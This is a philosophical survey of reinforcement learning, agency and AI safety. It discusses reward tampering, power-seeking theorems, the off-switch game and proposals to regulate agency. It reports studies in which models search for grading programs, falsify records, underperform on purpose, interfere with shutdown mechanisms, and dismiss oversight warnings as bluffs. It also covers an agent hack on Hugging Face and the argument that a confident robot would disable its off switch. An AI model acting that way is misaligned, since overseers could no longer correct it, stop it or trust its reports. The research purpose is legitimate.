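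Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably tamper with its reward. They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how well the world is going. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward. The agent's experience so far is consistent with reward depending on the number on the box or on the number the camera sees. The agent can find out which is true by holding a card with a 1 on it up to the camera.

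The agent can expect to gain from the test even if it thinks the camera hypothesis is unlikely. Suppose the box usually reads 0.6, the agent gives the camera hypothesis only a 10% chance, and $\gamma = 0.99$. If the hypothesis is true, the card raises every later reward by 0.4, which adds $0.4/(1-0.99) = 40$ to the discounted total. The expected gain is $0.1 \times 40 = 4$. Even if a failed test wasted a whole step's reward, the expected loss would be only $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$. Once the card works, the agent has a reason to stop anyone from taking it away. Cohen and his co-authors therefore argue that tampering leads to conflict with people.

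This argument applies to a planner that tries to maximise reward, models the process that delivers it, and values experiments for the information they provide. DQN lacks these capacities. It could find a trick like the gardener's bucket by chance while exploring, but it couldn't work one out in advance. The argument also assumes that the agent doesn't start with a strong bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended. If Turner is right that trained systems needn't seek reward, many of them will have no reason to use the card.

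### Power as a means to other ends

A system could pursue something other than reward and still want to stay switched on. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that survival, resources and self-improvement help with so many goals that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot that wants to deliver coffee therefore has a reason to stay switched on, even if it doesn't value its own existence.

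In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), Turner and his co-authors prove a version of this for RL. They measure the power of a state $s$ by how well an agent could do from there on average, across many possible reward functions $R$:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the best expected return available from $s$. The definition subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in that state and can't affect its reward, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. A robot that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one draw. A robot that can move between two states and stay in either has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher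 of two draws.

Those averages depend on which reward functions someone expects, so the theorems are instead based on counting the ways to reassign any given reward function's rewards to the states. Suppose a robot can end up switched off or in either of two rooms, and maximizes its long-run average reward. If the three rewards are all different, there are six ways to assign them. Being off gets the highest reward in two of the six, so the robot does better by avoiding shutdown in the other four. With 99 rooms, being off would be best in only 1% of the assignments.

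More generally, Turner and colleagues compare two sets of outcomes. If swapping some state labels turns the smaller set into part of the larger one, then at least as many reward assignments favour the larger set as the smaller. The proofs assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent sees the whole state, and that it follows an optimal policy. The main shutdown result applies to agents that maximise average reward, and it assumes that an agent cannot leave the off state.

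More power doesn't always make an action more likely to be optimal. In one counterexample, the first route leads to three places where the agent could stay, so its power is 3/4. The second route leads to only two of those places, so its power is 2/3. The second route is still the better choice two-thirds of the time, because the first route is a detour to those two places.

The theorems assume almost nothing about the agent's mind. They would apply to an enormous lookup table that lists the best action for every state, though few people would say that such a table wants to survive. The theorems do assume optimal behavior, which trained policies rarely achieve. Turner and colleagues expect their conclusions to carry over to learned policies. They also conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but note that they haven't proved that superintelligent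 systems will seek power.

### From useful to pursued

Having a billion dollars would help most people get what they want, but few people set out to become billionaires, because the attempt would take up their lives and probably fail. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses this kind of case to separate the claim that power would be useful to have from the claim that it would be rational to pursue. Predictions about what AI systems will do depend on the second claim, which doesn't follow from the first.

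To test the second claim, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and draws her desires at random. For any one-off choice between two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. This result differs from the count of rooms because the two models allow different desires. In Turner and colleagues' model, reward depends only on which state the agent is in. Gallow lets Sia care about everything that follows from her choice, including how she spends the time. For example, if she wants to calculate the digits of π, she might prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to seize humanity's atoms.

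Gallow does find some biases when Sia has three or more options. She tends to choose acts that leave less to chance. Suppose our uncertainty about how much she wants each possible outcome has a standard deviation of 1. For an act with one certain outcome, the standard deviation of its expected value to her is also 1. For a coin toss between two outcomes, it is $\sqrt{0.5^2+0.5^2} \approx 0.71$. The certain act is therefore more likely to have the highest expected value, and also more likely to have the lowest. Sia also tends to preserve her desires and to choose acts that give her more choices later. Gallow finds no similar bias towards survival or resources, and concludes that the biases only weakly support predictions of catastrophe.

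The bias towards keeping one's desires matters for tampering because a system that resists changes to its goal will also resist having its mistakes corrected. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Even if that is right, an agent could still have this bias.

Thorstad points out that the argument for catastrophe also depends on how far a system would go to gain power. He finds money useful and works to earn some, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. An AI system could likewise pursue some power without being willing to disempower humanity for it.

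He also questions the counting. Suppose designers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the system does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and never leaves. In the example with two rooms, 98 dream states would make Dreamland best in 98% of the assignments. By the reasoning that predicted resistance to shutdown, most agents would now enter Dreamland willingly. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would see little difference between being off and counting sheep, then the number of states in a model isn't a good guide to what the agent will do.

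I think this is a good objection to inferring behaviour from the count alone. Engineers don't choose reward functions at random, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, and training doesn't produce goals at random either. A stronger argument would start from a particular kind of training. If a system practises long tasks in which gathering resources or avoiding interruption usually helps, RL can strengthen those habits directly, regardless of how many reward functions would have favoured something else.

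Thorstad is also sceptical that training will produce goals bad enough to cause a catastrophe. He asked GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This counts against the old worry that machines will take instructions too literally. It is weaker evidence about what a system would do midway through a long task, because a system can correctly identify what people want without acting on it.

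### Leaving the off switch alone

Some researchers respond to these problems by changing the agent's objective. A robot that used ordinary inverse RL to infer your reward function, and then adopted it as its own, would try to drink your coffee itself. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, the person and the robot share one objective, the person's reward function, which only the person knows. The robot tries to maximize that reward while learning about it from what the person does, so feedback serves as evidence, as it does in de Font-Reaulx's theory of reward.

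Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this idea to ask when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act at once, bypassing human control; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the act and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch.

Suppose the act is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, and that the person knows which:

| What the robot does | If the act is good | If the act is bad | Expected value |
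|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | +1 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waits, and the person never errs | +1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Waits, and the person errs 40% of the time | +0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

Waiting is worth three times as much as acting when the person never errs, because the person blocks the act only when it would do harm. If the person errs with probability $e$, waiting is worth

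$$0.6(1-e) - 0.4e = 0.6 - e$$

so it stops being better than acting when $e$ reaches 0.4. The same calculation works for any probability $p$ of at least one half that the act is good. Acting is then worth $2p-1$ and waiting is worth $p-e$, so waiting is better only while $e < 1-p$. In other words, the robot should defer as long as the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 99% sure of itself will ignore anyone who errs more than 1% of the time.

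Waiting helps only because the robot treats the person's choice as information. If the person pressed the switch at random, waiting could never be worth more than 0.2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the act could be good or bad. A robot that is certain what the act is worth defers only to a perfectly rational person. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result when the person first communicates a preference and the robot uses it to estimate the person's utilities. If the person is only boundedly rational, a robot without uncertainty will disable its switch.

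A fixed error rate is a simplification. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. A person who misjudges an act worth +1 or −1 about 27% of the time would misjudge one worth +5 or −5 less than 1% of the time. For some people and tasks, though, the robot shouldn't defer at all. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

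Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because then it would be bad at working out what anyone wants. And if the robot has another source of information about the act's value, it might disable the switch, consult that source and decide for itself. The bigger limitation is that the game assumes the robot already aims to maximise the person's utility. If training has given it some other goal, the person's choice gives it no information about that goal, so it has no reason of this kind to wait.

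Deferring in this way requires more agency than tipping over a Lego brick, because the robot has to represent its own uncertainty about what is worth doing and predict how another agent will respond. DQN takes the score as given, so it has no such uncertainty to resolve. This proposal therefore makes systems safer by making them more sophisticated agents.

### Making systems less agentic

Others would rather build systems with less agency. Some safety researchers treat agency as a risk factor that comes in degrees, and look for traits such as planning, self-awareness, coherence, flexibility, choosing by consequences, and having large-scale goals. On this account, power makes a system dangerous only if its goals are big enough to benefit from that power and it will pursue them to extremes. Ordering ten coffees would make it slightly more likely that at least one arrives, but hardly anyone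 who wants a coffee thinks of doing this, even with plenty of money. An AI system might likewise keep its goals within sensible bounds.

These researchers also expect agency to depend on training rather than appear automatically as systems become more intelligent. A system that earns reward for solving mathematics problems, and never has a chance to acquire more computers during training, may learn to solve them only by thinking. A question-answering system could perhaps become far more knowledgeable than any person without planning to change anything. They concede that training in open-ended or competitive environments would make agency more likely, and that people sometimes extend goals from small settings to the whole world.

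In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed building a "Scientist AI" with no lasting goals of its own. It would have a world model that produces theories to explain data, and a second component that uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. Researchers could use it to speed up science or to check on AI agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm, and a separate rule would block the action if that probability was too high.

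Critics object on practical grounds that companies want agents, because an agent can do a whole job where a question-answering system can only advise on it. Chan and colleagues describe strong economic and military incentives to build agents. An adviser can also easily be turned into an agent. A short program could repeatedly ask it which action would most probably achieve some aim and then carry out the answer. The adviser would still only answer questions, but the combined system would plan and act. Using the adviser to check on agents partly answers the first objection, since it doesn't require everyone to give up agents, but it works only if the people who run agents use it.

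A predictor may also become an agent by accident. Chan and colleagues note that some predictive algorithms, depending on how engineers train them, can learn to change users' interests instead of getting better at predicting them. Suppose a company runs several versions of a program that predicts which videos people will watch, and each month copies the version with the best record. A version whose suggestions make people's tastes narrower and more predictable will tend to have the best record. Each prediction comes from ordinary supervised learning, but the monthly selection depends on the predictions' effects, which is close to the sensitivity that Butlin requires of an agent. To keep a system non-agentic, its developers would have to monitor this selection process as well as the network.

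A more philosophical objection is that agency isn't a *natural kind*, a category that exists regardless of our interests, as the chemical elements do. On this view, "agent" is a useful summary of many facts about how a system maintains itself, processes information and makes decisions. The summary works well for people but may mislead us about machines. In particular, we may assume that every agent, if it became capable enough, would consistently maximise some single quantity.

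The usual defence of that assumption is that inconsistent agents lose out under competition. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay for each swap and end up with the same item and less money. Levine gives this as one reason to expect competition to favour agents that behave like maximisers. But this argument doesn't show that an agent must be able to rank every pair of options. A woman might prefer being a good writer to being a mediocre one, and have no preference between either and law. She would lose out if she gave up good writing for law, and then law for mediocre writing. She can avoid this by refusing any swap that isn't a clear improvement, without deciding whether writing is better than law.

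This is a good reason not to predict AI behaviour from an ideal of pure maximisation, but it doesn't remove the risks. Developers can train systems towards goals for commercial reasons whether or not agency is a natural kind, and a system with only loosely connected habits can still cause harm, for example by blocking a doorway.

### Choosing ends as well as means

The robot in the off-switch game is uncertain about what people want, but it does not consider whether they should want it. Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, think this is the wrong model of rational agency. On an *instrumental* conception, a rational agent finds efficient means to whatever ends it has, while on a *substantive* conception, it also reasons about which ends are worth having.

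Wright and Sparks mainly criticize Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*. Russell compares giving a machine a fixed objective to King Midas's wish that everything he touched would turn to gold, and he recommends machines that try to find out what our objectives are. Wright and Sparks regard this as progress, because such a machine at least reasons about which ends to pursue. But they object that people sometimes want bad things, and that a machine that efficiently serves those wants isn't doing what there is good reason to do. They wouldn't even call it intelligent. They also think uncertainty plays an ad hoc role in Russell's account. An agent that responds to reasons would have a principled basis for being unsure about ends, since anyone thinking seriously about what is worth doing should sometimes be unsure.

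Bostrom holds that intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. Someone who reserves the word "intelligent" for machines with good goals can restate his worry as one about very capable machines. The dispute over the word matters little for safety, because refusing to call a machine intelligent doesn't make it less dangerous.

The more serious difficulty is how to build what Wright and Sparks describe. If Sripada is right, an RL agent can't assess its ultimate ends. Designers could reward it for acting morally, as in one of his examples, but they would still need a way to tell when it had done so. An agent that judges ends for itself may also conclude that ours are bad. If it is confident in that judgment and thinks people often get such things wrong, the off-switch calculation gives it a reason to act without waiting for human approval. Wright and Sparks don't claim that machines can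 be autonomous in Kant's sense, which would require a kind of freedom that machines may never have. But even their more modest proposal gives a machine grounds for overruling people, which makes it more important that the machine's uncertainty is accurate.

### Keeping people in control of their own lives

An AI system could also do what people want and still leave them with less control over their lives. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that aligning AI with human intentions isn't enough to prevent this, because AI systems help to shape those intentions. A system may be able to satisfy a preference more easily by changing the preference than by changing the world. People might not notice that they have less control, because they can feel more in control than they are.

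A restaurant recommender could change a person's preferences without any plan to manipulate her. Suppose a woman would enjoy Thai and Ethiopian food equally, and the recommender starts with an estimated value of 0 for both. It happens to suggest Thai food first, and she enjoys it. With a step size of 0.5 and a reward of 1, the estimate for Thai rises to 0.5. If the system always recommends the option with the highest estimate, it will suggest Thai food from then on. She likes every meal, so the system has done what she wanted each time. But if she always takes its advice, she never tries Ethiopian food, and after a year she may have come to prefer Thai.

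Mitelut and colleagues simulated systems that use temporal difference learning to recommend actions, and found that chance differences can grow. When the systems could also influence people's values, they changed those values drastically, even though their influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. The researchers suggest fixed limits on how far an AI system may affect values, and want designers to treat preserving human agency as a separate objective. They argue that people's intention to keep their agency is a poor safeguard, because a system that follows that intention can also change it.

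This seems right about systems that learn from the preferences they influence, but "preserving agency" is hard to turn into an objective. Rewarding a system for keeping people's options open would penalise a good guidebook, which helps readers partly by leaving out most restaurants. A designer could instead reward empowerment, meaning a person's influence over their later observations. Turner and colleagues cite games in which software that maximised a human player's empowerment was helpful, and software that minimised it behaved like an opponent. But empowerment doesn't account for what the person cares about, so a system could score well by giving someone a lot of control over things that don't matter to them.

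Mitelut and colleagues also think that AI systems will increasingly have to judge which actions preserve people's agency, because people won't be able to predict the long-term effects themselves. This would give the systems considerable power over the people they protect. Someone might sensibly decide to let a machine manage her savings permanently, and a system that stopped her for the sake of her future agency would override a choice she made as an agent.

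People can also lose control of AI when no individual system does anything wrong. Levine describes competitive pressure to hand decisions to technology that people don't understand, such as a trading program that outperforms human traders for reasons its makers can't explain. Firms that refuse to delegate lose business to those that do. Levine adds that companies and governments have stayed roughly in line with human interests partly because they consist of people, and that this may change if AI agents take over most of the work. An off switch on each agent would do little to prevent this, because a firm that used it would fall behind its competitors.

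## What reinforcement learning adds to language models

Developers first train a language model to predict text and then train it with RL, so researchers can compare the same network before and after RL. This comparison would be pointless for DQN, which moved at random before RL.

Butlin's argument about the first stage depends on a difference between training and use. A chatbot adds each word it produces to its own input, so it would be useful to choose words partly for their effect on what comes later. During training on text prediction, however, the model's guesses have no effect on what comes next, because the training text is fixed. The model therefore cannot learn to choose a word for what it makes possible later, so Butlin denies that a pure text predictor is an agent. He holds that this is true even of a model that has learned to look several words ahead, if it does so only to predict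 the next word better.

Text prediction can still supply a large part of what an agent needs. Butlin imagines a chatbot that has learned from human dialogue to predict how a user would respond to whatever it writes. If it could also evaluate the conversations it predicts, and chose its replies based on those evaluations, it would be acting instrumentally. RL is one way to add this ability to evaluate.

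### One response or many steps

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides RL for language models into training on human preferences, meant to make assistants helpful and safe, and training on checkable results, which teaches skills such as mathematics and programming. Butlin's test gives a clearer answer for some of this training than for the rest.

In preference training, a model typically writes one response to a prompt and receives one score. If the whole response counts as a single output, this is a bandit problem with an enormous number of possible actions, and Butlin doesn't generally count bandit learners as agents. He similarly says that comparing several candidate sentences before choosing one doesn't make a translation program an agent, because the program outputs whole sentences and doesn't select them for their effects on later inputs.

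If each word counts as an output, the same training looks different. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y_1,\dots,y_n$ the words of the response and $r$ its score. The basic policy-gradient update is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, r \sum_{t=1}^{n} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Training scales the change for every word, including the first, by the score for the finished response. If responses that begin by listing the known facts tend to end in better answers, that beginning becomes more likely, even though it received no reward of its own. Training is therefore sensitive to instrumental value, but only within one response, because it doesn't reward the model for what its reply leads the user to write next.

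Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is further from Butlin's standard. It uses no reward model and instead trains the language model on people's choices between pairs of responses, with a supervised objective. In the basic form of DPO, developers collect these pairs in advance, so the model's own attempts don't affect what it learns from. A model trained this way is a practical version of the network that copies only DQN's winning games. On Butlin's view, two chatbots could behave almost identically but differ in agency because one learned through DPO and the other through RL.

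What reinforcement learning adds is easiest to see in many-step training with tools. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) contrasts models that developers optimise for single responses with models that make a sequence of decisions in a changing environment. Suppose a model has to fix a bug and gets a reward of 1 if the program passes its tests at the end. It can start by editing the code or by running the program to see the error message. If attempts that start with running the program succeed 60% of the time and attempts that start with an edit succeed 20% of the time, training will favour running the program first. That step gets no reward of its own, but it changes what the model sees next in a way that makes a successful fix more likely.

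*Validity Is What You Need* uses a less demanding standard, the textbook definition of an agent as something that maximises utility over time, and counts chatbots trained on human approval as agents already. It also points out that dividing a job among several calls to a language model doesn't make the system any more goal-oriented. A developer can build an elaborate product around a text predictor this way without any further training.

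### Goals that arrive as text

In later work, Butlin considers these products, which philosophers call language agents. The usual example is a simulated town by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, in which software stores each character's memories and a language model writes the character's plans. Butlin first asks whether such systems are agents in any substantive sense, then whether they have desires. He and a philosopher on the other side of this debate both take seriously the view that mental states are defined by what they do in a system, and both are open to the idea that something could have interests without being conscious. They disagree about how much a state has to do before it counts as a desire.

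Suppose a character's memory includes the sentence "I want to give a party", and the character then sends out invitations. The sentence guides the character's behavior as a desire would, but it does so by prompting the model to continue a story about someone who wants a party. If a programmer deletes the sentence, the character may immediately stop caring about the party. RL could make a difference because it changes the network itself, so its effects don't depend on a sentence in memory.

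Sutton, the co-author of the standard RL textbook, called having a goal "the essence of intelligence" in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that predicting the next word doesn't count as having a goal because the prediction doesn't influence which word comes, an argument close to Butlin's. Patel replied that a model which had won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad seemed to have the goal of getting problems right. Sutton accepted that such models can have the goal of finding a proof, but said that mathematics is a special case because it resembles planning from known rules, whereas people and animals have to learn the consequences of their actions in the physical world.

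Training with software tools weakens this distinction. A model can't deduce which error message an unfamiliar program will produce, so it has to run the program and see. Sutton's other objection still applies to a model whose weights no longer change after release. He said such models aren't surprised by what happens, meaning that unexpected events don't lead them to adjust. Patel answered that models do change course within a single piece of reasoning. Voyager, the Minecraft program, showed that a system can accomplish a lot by storing what it learns outside the network, though Sutton would presumably want the network to learn as well.

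### How hard models try

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use their abilities in pursuit of a goal in the prompt. Their score compares a model's average result $R$ with the result of acting at random and with the result it could get by using its abilities fully:

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{R - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

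Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices would give an average height of 15 cm, and full use of the model's abilities would give 18 cm. If the model actually averages 17 cm, it scores 2/3, because it achieves 2 cm of the possible 3 cm improvement over random choices. A model that is bad at stacking blocks can still score 1 if it makes full use of its abilities.

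To estimate $R_{\text{full}}$, the researchers tested the necessary skills separately. In one task, a model could measure blocks any number of times, but each measurement was off by around 10%. The researchers first asked it to estimate the height of a single block, then used its errors to simulate how well it would choose blocks if it estimated heights as carefully in the larger task. Other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of similar height, sometimes while random events disrupted the building and irrelevant Wikipedia excerpts appeared in the environment's status updates.

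In tests of eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most goal-directed, but they too seemed to fall slightly short when they had to gather information. The ranking of models was similar across tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they remained well below what its abilities allowed.

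This design accounts for capability better than most. Rajcic and Søgaard, who doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, accept that in theory it could separate what a system can't do from what it doesn't try to do. But it doesn't isolate the effect of RL. The eight models differed in size, data and training, and the researchers left out reasoning models because these often made up the environment's responses. RL may also have lowered some scores. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to give short answers and finish promptly, which would discourage extra measurements. A model could then seem less goal-directed in the tower task because training had given it a competing aim.

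In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the behaviour and internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved through text versions of grid mazes. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. Probes of the network's activity recovered a rough map of the maze and plans several moves long, and the model's actions broadly fitted both. After the model had reasoned in text, its activity contained less information about the layout and more about the next move.

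When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, the key was useless, but GPT-OSS-20B still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves took it towards the key. Langosco and colleagues' system also collected keys it didn't need, because keys had always been useful in its RL training. GPT-OSS-20B might have acquired a similar habit from RL, or it might have learned from ordinary text that characters in games collect keys. Arghal and colleagues tested only one model and had no version from before RL, so their results can't show which explanation is correct.

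### Following a model through training

Several studies vary the amount of RL more directly. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Ethan Perez and colleagues gave models questionnaires. Models with more RL from human feedback more often expressed a preference for avoiding shutdown. Varying the amount of RL is the right approach, but a questionnaire measures what a model writes about itself, which may have little to do with how it would act.

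InstrumentalEval, a 2025 benchmark, compared models trained by RL on task results with models trained by RL from human feedback, to see which more often pursued instrumental goals such as copying themselves. A difference between the groups would be poor evidence about the effect of RL itself, because both had been through some RL and they also differed in capability. A weaker model may fail to pursue a goal only because it lacks the ability.

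Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), of OpenAI, compared versions of o3 saved at different points in a single RL run, before any safety training. They counted how often the model's written reasoning discussed how someone might score or monitor it when the task didn't raise the subject, which they call "metagaming". Metagaming increased over the run in tests of both capability and alignment. On the alignment tests, explicit remarks that the model was undergoing such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples, although the run included no training on alignment tasks. The model also began to search its files for a grading program. In one test, metagaming increased while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so the increase wasn't just a result of writing more.

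*a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a simpler test on the same model. The prompt asked for one kind of number, while a hint about grading indicated that the opposite kind would earn reward. The late version followed the hint more often than the early version or the released model. It did so even when the researchers wrote the hint in a programming language designed to be unreadable. Warnings that people would review any such case reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it, and in some runs the model's reasoning dismissed the warning as a bluff.

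These comparisons hold the original text training fixed, and the researchers can give every version the same prompts and tools. They can't hold capability fixed, because RL raises it. A late version might follow hidden hints partly because it is better at finding them. But if it were simply better at picking up on preferences, it should also have become more sensitive to those of users and developers, and Højmark and colleagues found comparatively little change there.

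*Reward hacking* means earning reward by a route that the designers didn't intend, such as altering a test so that faulty code passes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats it as a weakness common to all the main kinds of RL for language models, since each relies on a score that only approximates what people want. Højmark and colleagues also compared OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with a copy that had received extra training to cheat on tests. Changing what the models believed about the grader shifted the original's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average and the copy's by 86. The extra training is the main difference between the two models, but because it was training in cheating, the result doesn't show that ordinary RL has the same effect.

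Models that learn to hack their rewards can also behave worse in situations unlike their training, as they did in 2025 experiments cited by Højmark and colleagues. Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran some of the same tests on o3 during its RL run and did not find this effect. They also found no sign that the model had adopted a villainous character, even when it took actions that its developers would not have wanted. The difference may be because successful reward hacking was rare in that part of o3's training. If so, the risk of wider misbehaviour depends on which behaviour RL rewards as well as on how much RL a model undergoes.

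Later safety training had mixed effects on o3. In a test where the model could falsify records, it did so in 95.2% of samples late in the RL run, compared with 0.7% for the released model. Reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the released model behaves well for better reasons or has stopped writing down the bad reasons. In another test, where a high score would supposedly prevent the model's release, deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

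### Reward, character or persistence

The same misbehaviour can have different explanations. A model that cheats may have learned to pursue reward. It may be imitating a character learned from text, such as a cunning hacker or an AI that resists control. Or it may be persisting with a task and treating rules like any other obstacle.

In *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist divides the first explanation into two. A model with "flexible reward-pursuit" does whatever it thinks will earn reward in its current situation, while a model with "reward-instilled reflexes" repeats habits that earned reward in training, even where they no longer help. Nostalgebraist's example of a reflex is a tendency to make work look more successful than it is. Anthropic's Claude Opus readily agrees that a particular user dislikes this but keeps doing it.

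This is close to a devaluation test, in which a rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants is judged to be acting from habit. By this standard, a model that keeps trying to impress someone it has correctly described as unimpressed is also acting from habit. The versions of o3 that changed their behaviour when their beliefs about the grader changed look more like a rat that stops pressing. One model could show both patterns. It might think about graders in tasks that resemble its RL training but not in ordinary conversation.

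Nostalgebraist reports a similar experience with GPT-5.6 Sol, using it almost daily for programming without seeing it cheat. In tests by the evaluation organisation METR, the same model cheated so often that METR couldn't give it a meaningful score. In a reply, Schoen objected that other people do see models cheat in everyday programming. Another reader suggested that RL may also produce the good behaviour, if developers also train on realistic requests with graders that are harder to fool. If so, it would be wrong to attribute all helpful behaviour to the imitated character and all harmful behaviour to RL.

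Persistence at a task is the simplest explanation of some behaviour that looks like self-preservation. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave models tools and a task in an environment with a shutdown mechanism, and some models interfered with the mechanism while trying to finish. The title of their 2026 paper, listed in *ShutdownMod* (2026), attributes the resistance to incomplete tasks. A model that leaves the mechanism alone once it has finished probably wasn't trying to survive for its own sake. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering* likewise warns that a model's choice to stay on in a test doesn't show that self-preservation motivated it. RL could still be responsible for this persistence, since a reward for completed tasks gives a model no reason to leave one unfinished.

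The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, in which AI agents adopted their goal from another agent, shows how hard it can be to choose between these explanations outside an experiment. Nostalgebraist describes the hack as an attempt to cheat on a test, which suggests that the agents were pursuing reward. But an agent that adopted the goal from a message may have been responding as it was trained to respond to any message that sets a task. Some commenters on Nostalgebraist's essay thought that a little mischievous hacking fit the characters that chatbots usually play.

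Investigators used the agents' written reasoning to help reconstruct how the agents planned the hack. That reasoning is weaker evidence of why they planned it, because a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing the belief down. There was also no comparison with the same agents before RL.

Levine uses the incident to question whether an AI system's goals really belong to its human operator. No operator had this goal, so it is natural to attribute it to the agents. But they had nothing at stake in it, so it wasn't theirs in Barandiaran's sense, and Hattiangadi could still deny that they wanted anything. The incident does suggest that RL can give a system something other than a fixed goal. A model trained on thousands of different tasks may have learned to pursue whatever goal its input contains, which would be dangerous if it didn't check who put the goal there.

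### Regulating agency directly

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose that regulators measure and limit agency separately from intelligence. They choose three dimensions that recur in the literature. *Preference rigidity* is how consistently a system keeps its preferences across tasks, whatever the tasks require. *Independent operation* is how far it proceeds on its own assumptions instead of asking people. *Goal persistence* is how far it keeps adapting its approach to reach a goal when its first attempts fail.

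Their method would use probes like those that found routes in the Sokoban network. For each dimension $d$, researchers would look for a direction $v_d$ in the model's internal activity $h$ that corresponds to more or less of the trait. An "agency slider" would then change the activity while the model runs:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha_d\, v_d$$

A second probe would measure the result, and a controller would adjust $\alpha_d$ until the measurement matched the chosen setting. Boddy and Joseph suggest that an agent in critical infrastructure might have high persistence but little independence or rigidity, while a research assistant could have more independence.

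With such measurements, regulators could require tests before release and set different limits for different industries. Insurers could charge more for agents that score highly, giving companies a reason to build less agentic ones. Regulators could also set an absolute ceiling on agency to prevent harm to society as a whole.

Boddy and Joseph acknowledge that the proposal still needs testing. It assumes that each trait corresponds to a direction that researchers can find and change without disturbing much else. Levine calls current methods of steering models this way "often brittle and unreliable". Companies would also have an incentive to train models until they passed. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that training against a probe can teach a model to avoid detection, so a low reading might no longer indicate low agency. Regulators would have to keep some of their probes out of training.

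The three dimensions also leave out a system's goals. High persistence is useful in an agent that keeps a power station running and harmful in one that is breaking into a website. In the Hugging Face case, limiting independent operation might have helped more than limiting persistence, if each agent had been required to ask a person before accepting a task from another program.
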